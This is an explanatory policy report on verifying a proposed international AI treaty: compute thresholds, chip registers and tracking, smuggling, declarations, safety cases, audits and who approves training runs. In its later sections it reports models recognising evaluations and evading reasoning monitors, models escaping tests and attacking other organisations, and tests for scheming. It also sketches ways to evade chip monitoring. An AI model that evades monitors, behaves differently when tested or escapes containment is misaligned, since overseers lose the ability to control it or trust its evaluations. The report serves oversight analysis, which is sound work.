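Consolidation also has a military purpose. A few large sites are easier for other states to watch than many small ones, and easier to disable if a government attempts a breakout, a rush to build a superintelligence before anyone can stop it.

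### The arithmetic behind sixteen chips

The limit of 16 follows from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses 8-bit numbers (FP8), which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and that chips achieve half their rated speed in practice. These two factors cancel out, so each chip performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the same as its rated 16-bit speed. Sixteen chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶.

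At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP, the threshold for needing approval, takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The owner of a legal, unregistered cluster could therefore complete a run that needs approval in about a week without being noticed. A run of the prohibited size, 10²⁴ FLOP, would take the same cluster a hundred times as long, or two years. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish it in 1.2 days.

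The margin is much smaller for post-training of older models, which the draft limits to 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen chips can reach that limit in 73 days, so a small group with half a million dollars of hardware could download a free model and break the rule without owning anything it had to declare.

The technical body could narrow the gap by lowering the limit, for example to eight chips. But a lower limit would apply to more ordinary owners, and small sets of chips are the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because they doubt that anyone could enforce a lower number.

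As training methods improve, both this limit and the training thresholds would have to fall. If training became three times as efficient each year, the largest safe unmonitored cluster would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three.

Owners could also link small clusters over the internet. Sixty sets of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster, but ordinary connections would slow them down. This would be illegal because the draft treats chips that share a task as one cluster, but an inspector visiting any one of the sixty sites would find a permitted number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives distributed training as a reason to track the chips themselves rather than rely on spotting secret data centres.

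### Following new chips from the factory

Governments have to search for existing chips, but they can track new ones from the start. Under Article VI, the technical body coordinates the monitoring of each AI chip from manufacture to installation in a declared cluster. This covers production of the processor and its memory, testing, packaging, assembly into servers, sale and delivery. Inspectors could compare the chip counts at successive steps and ask about any shortfall. If they cannot monitor a plant, it has to stop making AI chips until they can.

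Few industries would be easier to monitor than AI chip production, because a handful of companies dominate it. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips come from one family of TSMC production processes, which probably only two or three plants can run. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need in large amounts. This memory also helps inspectors tell an AI chip from a smartphone chip made in the same factory.

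China is building its own chip supply chain and already produces some notable AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well. Taiwan's disputed status complicates its membership of any treaty. The draft's commentary cites the example of nuclear safeguards, which Taiwan accepts through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) even though it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

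Under the draft, sales of chips between members have a presumption of approval, but each sale of chip-making equipment needs the consensus of the governing council. The rule for equipment is stricter because chips last only a few years, while a country that joined the treaty, built factories and then left could go on producing chips for much longer. The council may also cap yearly chip production so that no member builds up a stock for a breakout.

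Stopping chip production altogether would be easier to police, but the world would go without new chips for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues therefore keep a halt as a fallback in case monitoring fails.

### Correct entries and complete ones

In nuclear safeguards, a state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out.

Inspectors can check that a declaration is correct by visiting the site, counting the chips and comparing their serial numbers with the manufacturer's records. They can then use cameras to confirm that the chips have not been moved. None of this requires new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could start immediately if governments allowed access.

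Completeness is much harder to establish, because it concerns every place that the state did not declare. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, but perfect accounts from all of them would not rule out a secret one. A 1997 model agreement therefore gives IAEA inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material. The agency has also relied on intelligence from member states, including satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment work.

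Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. In a country with a million H100-equivalents, a register that is 99 percent complete would miss 10,000 chips, enough for a forbidden training run in little more than a day.

However, a forbidden training run is not necessarily dangerous. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 19 months to repeat Grok 4's training run of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same speed per chip, and a cluster of 1,000 would need 16 years. A register that misses some small clusters can therefore still prevent a secret project on the scale of the 2025 frontier, as long as training methods don't improve. If training efficiency tripled each year, after two years the larger cluster would need only about two months.

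### Which searches work at which size

Appendix D of the draft rates eleven search methods for clusters of different sizes, once for a government searching its own territory and once for foreign verifiers checking on that government. Scher and colleagues relied on their own judgement for the ratings, since nobody has yet tried such a search. The table lists the methods they consider very useful to foreign verifiers, except the state's own declaration. The power figures include only the chips, at 700 watts each.

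| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Power for the chips | Target date for registration | Most useful to foreign verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 70 MW | Day 1 | Satellites, power data, sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 7 MW | Day 1 | The same, and black-market monitoring |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 700 kW | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers, black-market monitoring |
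| 100 | 117 days | 70 kW | Day 100 | The same as for 1,000 |
| 16 | 2 years | 11 kW | Year 2 | Sales records, whistleblowers, black-market monitoring |

The largest data centres are hard to hide. They occupy a lot of land, give off heat that satellites can detect, and need substations and high-voltage lines. A government could disguise one as an aluminium smelter or a desalination plant, which use similar amounts of power, so the appendix suggests inspecting all smelters. Burying the power lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible to satellites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

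The commentary is less confident about finding data centres with about 1,000 chips, and calls the prospects unclear. Satellites are only somewhat useful at that size, and electricity use no longer stands out. Searchers would have to rely on documents and people, such as the sales records of chip makers and server companies and the technicians who install cooling systems. Below 100 chips, the commentary expects the search to become "quite difficult". Sixteen H100s, for example, draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car.

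A government has more options on its own territory than foreign verifiers do. It can offer to buy chips or subsidise their electricity if the owners bring them in, and police can pose as buyers or sellers to catch smugglers. Foreign verifiers could hardly run such stings in another country. They also have the harder task, since a small cluster they miss might belong to a hobbyist or be one of a hundred that a government has deliberately scattered.

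The appendix also rates mandatory reporting as very useful to foreign verifiers for covered clusters of every size. This seems generous, because a state would leave a secret project out of its report, and verifiers need to detect such omissions. Sales records and whistleblowers provide better evidence because the state does not fully control them.

The draft sets conflicting deadlines. Article V gives states 120 days to locate, list and consolidate every covered cluster, while the appendix allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A government that took the full two years would be in breach of the treaty for about twenty months. The commentary considers staged deadlines in the treaty itself, which would resolve the conflict but give a dishonest state more time to hide chips.

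### Challenge inspections

If a state suspects that another has an undeclared site, it can ask for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a place the other state never offered for checking. Under Article X of the draft, the request must rest on credible information and goes to the governing council. Once the council approves it, the suspected state must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, so the state could still wipe a disk but would struggle to remove a thousand servers.

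Each state would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year, unless the council agreed on another number. Both the state requesting the inspection and the state under suspicion would have to approve the inspectors.

The difficulty is that the council must approve inspections by consensus. Its only members at first are the United States and China, and the draft does not exclude a member from decisions about itself. Each could therefore block any inspection on its own territory, even though they are the two countries most capable of a secret project.

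Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the MIRI draft nothing happens until every council member agrees, whereas an inspection under the convention goes ahead unless its council stops it. *Article IX* of the convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state. The head of the convention's organisation chooses the team and must give the inspected state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. Doing so takes a three-quarter majority of all its members, who must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the state that made the request nor the state under suspicion takes part in the decision.

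If a treaty with a two-member council copied the convention's rule, the council could never block an inspection. When the United States asked to inspect a site in China, for example, neither country could vote. Both governments would probably resist this, since a suspected site might be a military base. But the case for a veto looks weaker given that the convention lets the inspected state protect sensitive equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons. The limit of 20 inspections would also restrain a rival that wanted to use them for spying.

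If one power vetoed an inspection, the other would still have its own intelligence services, and the refusal itself would be suspicious. An automatic right to inspect may also go unused. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The draft's rule may work well enough for third countries, since Washington and Beijing would often both want to know what was happening there.

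### Smuggling as a test of chip tracking

Since 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Like a treaty register, these controls require officials to know where chips go after the manufacturer sells them, but officials often have not known.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Trade statistics give a partial check on this very uncertain estimate. Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap is equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s, or fewer after subtracting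 the cost of the servers and the smugglers' margin. The figures are consistent with large-scale smuggling but do not prove it, and they cover only one route.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) draws on Chinese government records, trade data and company data. The report, written for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the ownership of an importer that handled $4.6 billion of chips. Grunewald (2026) judged in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

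Megaspeed, an importer based in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald. Investigators suspect it of smuggling some into China. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how easily Megaspeed passed the checks. In November 2023 it had no customers and almost no money, yet Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider four days after a new Singaporean entity became its owner. Suppliers needed no export licence because the company was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but the company kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers.

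On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

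McGuire thinks the most important question of the hearings was how many chips have been diverted, and Huang did not answer it. The number matters for a treaty because Appendix D relies heavily on sales records. A manufacturer's records identify the first buyer, but the chips may then change hands several more times. Scher and colleagues expect that even a classified government project will have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point, but the Megaspeed affair suggests that tracing can fail after one or two sales.

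Still, export controls are a harder test than a treaty would be in one important way, because China has no duty to help the United States enforce them, whereas a treaty would oblige it to search for the chips and let inspectors check the results. The draft's register also has no field for how an owner obtained the chips, so a Chinese company could declare smuggled ones without admitting to smuggling in that entry. After that, every transfer, including resales, would need approval. The existing stock remains the weak point, because a government that wanted a secret project could leave some of the smuggled chips undeclared, and the manufacturers' records would not show that it had them.

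### Chips that report where they are

Chips could also help to show where they are. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key (a secret code stored inside the chip) and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go both ways, so a chip whose reply arrives after 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. The chip's owner could make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not nearer.

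The method fails if someone extracts the key. Scher and Thiergart warned that the owner could then fake the chip's location, for instance by leaving a small computer with the copied key in Singapore while the chip was being used in China. They therefore think remote location checks would probably need chips that are harder to tamper with. Scher and colleagues treat location firmware as a supplement, more useful against private smugglers than against governments.

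Location tracking for AI chips seems to be ready for ordinary commercial use. Alphabet reportedly already tracks its own AI chips to guard against theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for a law on the subject, says working prototypes exist on H100s. Nvidia has deployed a product, Fleet Intelligence. Huang told senators it would help detect and prevent smuggling, but the written statement does not explain how it works.

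These campaigners want the Chip Security Act, which eight members of Congress from both parties introduced in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately acknowledged that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

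In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not yet law, and Congress was considering including it in the annual defence act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. A location check would qualify, and so would periodic audits of the buyer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners who can predict an audit can move chips away beforehand. The objection seems sound, and it applies equally to treaty inspections on a fixed schedule.

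Location checks also do nothing about remote use, because the chips are where their owners say they are. At the hearing, senators complained that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A separate American rule of 16 November bars China from renting large quantities of chips that it may not buy. According to McGuire, the rule also requires licences for exports of AI chips to five countries, including those three. A treaty register would list the chips under the country that hosts them, and inspectors there would check what the chips compute, whoever the customer is.

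The Chip Security Act has a more basic gap as a first step towards such a register, because it covers only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. Washington would learn more about where exported chips are, but China would learn nothing about the chips in American data centres. Without that information, China would be very unlikely to open its own sites to inspectors.

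## What a developer and its government would have to declare

A register shows inspectors where the chips are. Before a training run starts, an authority also needs to know what the developer plans to do with them, and proposals differ on what it should ask for. Scher and colleagues want it to ask for the training code and data themselves. Under most licensing proposals, the developer would submit a plan and evidence that the run will be safe.

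### The file in the MIRI draft

Under Article IV, the state makes the report, even when a private company does the training. The developer therefore gives its documents to its own government, which passes them to the treaty's technical body. The report must arrive before the run begins. The draft requires 14 days' notice for moving a chip but sets no minimum notice for a training run.

The technical body can ask for any other document about the run, in addition to all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. It can refuse the run if its staff do not get enough access to the data. It also approves in advance a set of small changes the developer may make during training, and the state reports each change when it happens. Engineers often have to adjust a run that has become unstable, and would lose days if every adjustment needed a new permit.

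Under the draft, inspectors have to establish that the run is small enough and that it uses only known methods. This is simpler than forecasting the model's abilities or arguing that the model will be safe, neither of which the draft requires.

Inspectors can check the FLOP estimate using other figures in the file. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹¹) = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. If the developer has declared half that figure, or has reserved twice as many chips as the run needs, the inspectors can ask why before they sign.

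The data are harder to check. Four hundred billion tokens are roughly 300 billion words, which would take one person about 2,300 years to read at a normal pace without sleep. Staff would have to search the data with software and read only samples, so they could easily miss a small set of harmful documents.

A government could not meet the article's requirement to provide "all training data" before a reinforcement learning run, because much of that data consists of the model's own attempts at practice tasks, made during the run. It could provide the tasks and the programs that score the attempts. The article does not mention these separately, but its demand for all training code would probably cover them.

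### The list of approved techniques

The approved list, which the draft calls the AI Technique Whitelist, applies to every run above 10²² FLOP. The draft defines AI methods broadly, including network design, the procedures that adjust a network's weights, data selection and generation, the division of work among chips, and reinforcement learning algorithms. According to Scher and colleagues, an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

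A list of permitted techniques avoids two problems with a list of forbidden ones, which would always lag behind research and would reveal to researchers which methods were worth trying. But it would also delay harmless innovation. A hospital with a new way of training a diagnostic model, for example, would have to wait for the technical body to add the method or grant an exemption.

The draft does not name any technique that would be on the list, and how well the list would work depends on how detailed the entries are. An entry that read only "transformer" would allow thousands of variants, some probably much more efficient than others. If the entry gave exact formulas, correcting a minor fault could require a new entry. Two approved techniques might also work far better together than either does alone, so inspectors would need enough expertise to recognise an important new combination and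 the authority to reject it even though every part was on the list.

### Licences and risk assessments

ControlAI proposes three licences, each with its own declaration. For a training licence, the developer must present detailed plans for reducing risk, in line with the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The plans must include procedures for shutting down a system that poses an unacceptable risk. For a compute licence, a cloud provider or data-centre operator must track its hardware and verify the identity of its customers, as banks do. The regulator can then compare what a developer says about a training run with the records of the company that rented out the chips.

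Application licences are approved automatically for products that do not significantly increase a licensed model's abilities. Unless the regulator does its own tests, the applicant's judgement of whether a product meets that condition would determine whether anyone reviewed the application.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a gradual route to approval. At first, developers would only have to notify the government of a planned frontier run. Later they would have to submit a structured case that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually the regulator would have to approve the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The case would cover the model's expected abilities and risks, the developer's information security, and its plans for testing the model. Outside assessors would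 comment on the case, or auditors would carry out the risk assessment themselves.

Belfield uses a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and one at the fifth can stop the most capable states. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, so a regulator that insisted on the higher levels would have had to refuse every frontier training run.

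Belfield argues that the paperwork would take little extra effort, since companies already plan such expensive runs carefully. That seems optimistic, because a company can accept an engineer's informal judgement in its own planning, but a regulator needs an argument outsiders can follow and evidence they can check.

The table compares the main statements in the three proposals. None of the proposals names the person who must sign, so the table gives the responsible organisation. Drills and attempted break-ins are examples of evidence that an authority could request.

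| Statement | Who makes it | Evidence | When outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | Government, using the developer's figures | Model size, amount of data, chips, schedule | Before and during training |
| Only approved techniques (Scher and colleagues) | Government | The code | Before training; whether the chips run that code, only during it |
| Training data (Scher and colleagues) | Government | Supervised access to the data | Samples before training; the model's own attempts, only during it |
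| Changes to the run (Scher and colleagues) | Government | Reports and logs | During training |
| Shutdown procedure (ControlAI) | Developer | Written plan, drills | Partly before training |
| Identity of customers (ControlAI) | Data-centre operator | Customer and hardware records | Before and during training |
| Security (Belfield) | Developer | Audits, attempted break-ins | Before and during training |
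| Test plan (Belfield) | Developer | The plan | Its quality before training; whether the developer followed it, afterwards |
| Expected abilities and risks (Belfield) | Developer, perhaps with an outside assessor | Earlier and smaller models | During training or afterwards |

Before training starts, outsiders can check much of what the MIRI draft asks for. The hardest part to check is the forecast of the system's abilities, which matters most to a licensing decision.

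### False statements

The MIRI draft's presumption about superintelligence covers only unauthorised training, so a developer that won approval with false documents could argue that it was exempt. A clause cancelling any approval based on a false statement would remove that argument. ControlAI would let a regulator withdraw licences, delete AI systems and prosecute developers, but it proposes these penalties for breaking its prohibitions on dangerous capabilities and does not mention lies in an application.

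National law could fill part of the gap. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is already a crime, usually with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors could use such a law against a company officer who understated the FLOP or hid some of the code. A false forecast would be harder to punish, because an officer who wrongly predicted that a model would be harmless may have believed it. An authority could instead make the officer certify that the file includes every relevant test result the company has, so that leaving one out would be a false statement of fact.

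A government that is part of the deception is very unlikely to prosecute a company for lying on its behalf, so other member states would have to rely on the treaty's own inspections and penalties.

### Trade secrets

American and Chinese developers would have to show their code to inspectors from the other country. The MIRI draft would let inspectors see the data only under supervision, on a system that logs what they open and prevents copying. They could work at the training site or through a secure connection that the technical body had approved, but they could not take storage devices or data away. The rules are also meant to protect personal and medical records, classified material and banking data.

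Inspectors can still remember what they read. The technical body also shares information about declared runs with Washington and Beijing, and it can demand copies of the model during and after training. The 20-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes about 40 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so it would fit on a memory stick. A body that collected such models from many companies would be an obvious target for spies.

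The secrets would be less valuable under the MIRI draft than in today's industry, because the permitted models are well below the frontier and use methods on a common list. If frontier models were licensed, the file would contain much more valuable secrets, although a national regulator could at least keep them from foreign governments. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of an audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive for auditors to read. The auditors would then have to trust the summary, which is harder if the developer supplied the AI.

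### Deciding before the model exists

Even with a complete and honest file, the authority must decide before anyone knows what the model can do. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by training a series of small models and extrapolating from the results. This works fairly well for the average error in predicting text, which tends to fall smoothly as training computation grows, but less well for particular abilities.

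Suppose a cyberattack takes 100 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the attack in about 0.6% of attempts (0.95¹⁰⁰). At 99% per step it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. A steady improvement in the individual steps would look as if a dangerous ability had suddenly appeared. A forecaster could predict this by testing the model on the steps, but only if they had thought of that attack.

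An authority could also approve a run in stages. It would let the developer train up to a checkpoint, test the unfinished model and then decide whether training may continue. The MIRI draft would allow this because it includes the power to demand checkpoints and to pause a run or a whole class of runs. The industry-wide limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 would work similarly. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the threshold or what a developer must do to pass.

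The distance between checkpoints matters because a model's abilities can change quickly as compute grows. OpenAI's first safety framework provided for tests at least every time effective training compute, which also takes account of better algorithms, doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post about it. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A fivefold increase is a little more than two doublings, so it would include at least two tests under OpenAI's schedule. If tests came only at every fivefold increase, the whole change could happen between one test and the next.

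A model fresh from pre-training often follows instructions badly, so testers may underestimate its abilities. OpenAI's early framework dealt with this by fine-tuning the model for dangerous abilities before the test. An authority that wanted to do the same would need its own chips and specialists, or would have to trust the developer's staff to try hard.

The meaning of a test result is also uncertain. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording a prompt can considerably change a model's score, and that Britain's AI Security Institute does not think current evaluations can certify a system as safe. They also describe Righetti's view that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

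A harmless test result is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported more signs than before that the model could tell when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI showing that awareness of being tested affects how models behave. A harmless result at a checkpoint is therefore weaker grounds for permission than it was, though a dangerous result is still a good reason to stop.

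Very low limits avoid most of these difficulties. Developers have already trained many models below the MIRI draft's upper limit, so an authority considering a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP could look at what earlier models of that size could do. The comparison is only valid if the new run uses similar methods, and the approved-techniques list is most useful for ensuring that it does. The comparison could still fail if, for example, a much stronger model had generated the training data. But the authority can make a reasonably well-informed decision within these limits, because it refuses all the runs it knows least about, including every run at the frontier.

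### Safety cases

Allowing some frontier runs requires another basis for deciding which ones, and many proposals use the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. ControlAI would forbid the development of any AI that lacks one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends only that governments consider using them to judge whether companies comply with future rules.

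A developer seeking approval to train a system has to make its case before the system exists. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from doing so, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or, for very powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

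Before training, a claim that a model will be unable to cause serious harm is a forecast, and nobody can examine the character of an untrained model. Control measures are a better basis for a declaration because they already exist. Inspectors can try to break out of the sealed computing environment where the model will work, or use an existing model to attack it. These tests show how well the environment resists today's attackers, but the new model may be more skilful. Still, the developer has to predict only whether the model could escape from one known environment, whereas a case for public release must cover everything users might do with it.

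Companies have begun to write such documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration and doubted that they could easily become as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

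卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes OpenAI's training safety guidelines, which cover three technical areas. Staff and AI agents review the training data and repair practice tasks that a model could cheat on. Engineers secure the environment in which the model runs and keep records that nobody can alter. Monitoring systems raise alarms, and if no one responds to a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the training team's case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a newly discovered flaw undermines the case, OpenAI must activate its plan for pausing all affected runs.

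In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the measures the company had put into practice. It separates research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training takes place without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An outside inspector could test each of these claims before a run, but the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes somebody to notice a problem.

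These are more demanding than OpenAI's earlier rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards during development only for models at the highest, "Critical" level of ability, so the company first had to recognise that a model had reached that level. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. The assessments in it cover models released to the public and some internal use, so a regulator could not rely on them for a decision about training.

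The dissenting report works only if employees feel free to write it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes two employees who warned executives about weak security months before OpenAI models escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. The executives wanted to keep to the release schedule and did not act on the warnings. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its safety-case programme. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and denied leaking to the press. The letter gives only their side, but it and the ignored warnings are good reasons not to let a company's internal review replace a public one.

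### Outside auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits by independent experts. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. AAL-1 was the highest level the industry had reached at the beginning of 2026. AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information and a view of the whole company, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4.

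A treaty under which rival states licensed frontier training would need something close to AAL-4, the audit level designed to withstand deception, since each side would suspect the other of deceiving it. The MIRI draft needs less because its inspectors look at the code, the data and the size of the run, and do not have to judge whether a company's account of its safety is sound.

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit finding misleading within days or weeks. A large training run may last for months. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw it automatically when an assumption fails. A training permit could likewise lapse if, for example, the developer added new practice tasks or someone found a hole in the sealed environment.

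Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, argues that auditors need to work inside the company. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites METR's argument that tests just before release come too late, and adds that they reveal little about the company's own controls. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says a developer must be able to claim with confidence that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect reasoning about subversion if it occurred.

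An auditor could check only some of Apollo's claims before a training run, by examining the practice tasks for rewards that encourage subversion and testing the monitors on an earlier model. Checking the rest requires a trained model, so the claims are better suited to deciding whether training may continue than whether it may begin.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Six people from Apollo were to spend four months inside the company, looking at training, tests and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement did not meet Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

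Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", and OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo had at least secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. The MIRI draft would give its technical body a stronger remedy, because the body could refuse a run if it had insufficient access to the data.

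## Who would hold the power to approve or refuse

Once a government has reported a planned training run, someone has to decide whether to approve it. Different proposals give this power to inspectors from two rival states, the staff of an international agency, a group of government testing institutes, or each country's own regulator. A few would let only one organisation train frontier models. The choice affects how many dangerous runs go ahead, how many harmless ones are blocked, and which countries control the technology.

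### Two signatures at the data centre

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both sign before a run above 10²² FLOP can start, and either side may refuse or demand changes. The rule applies in every member state, so a company in Texas and a university in Brazil would each need both signatures.

Article IV requires inspectors to check that the code uses only approved techniques, but it does not limit their grounds for refusing. They don't have to give reasons or meet a deadline, and the developer has no right of appeal under the article. Chinese inspectors could therefore hold up an American training run over a trade dispute, or vice versa. A shortage of inspectors could also cause delays. If each run took a pair of inspectors two weeks, a pair could handle about 25 a year, and a thousand applications a year would require 40 pairs.

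The treaty's technical body can also refuse or pause a training run. The two-member Executive Council sits above it and appoints its head, the Director-General, for a four-year term, which the council can renew once or cut short. Each council member can veto any decision of the technical body, which also weakens challenge inspections and findings of violation.

Under a literal reading of Article III, a country could veto an order to pause its own training run. If an American model showed alarming abilities halfway through training and the technical body ordered a pause, the United States could veto the order. China could not stop the run by withholding its signature, because its inspectors would have signed before training began. Letting either country's inspectors withdraw their approval during training would solve this problem.

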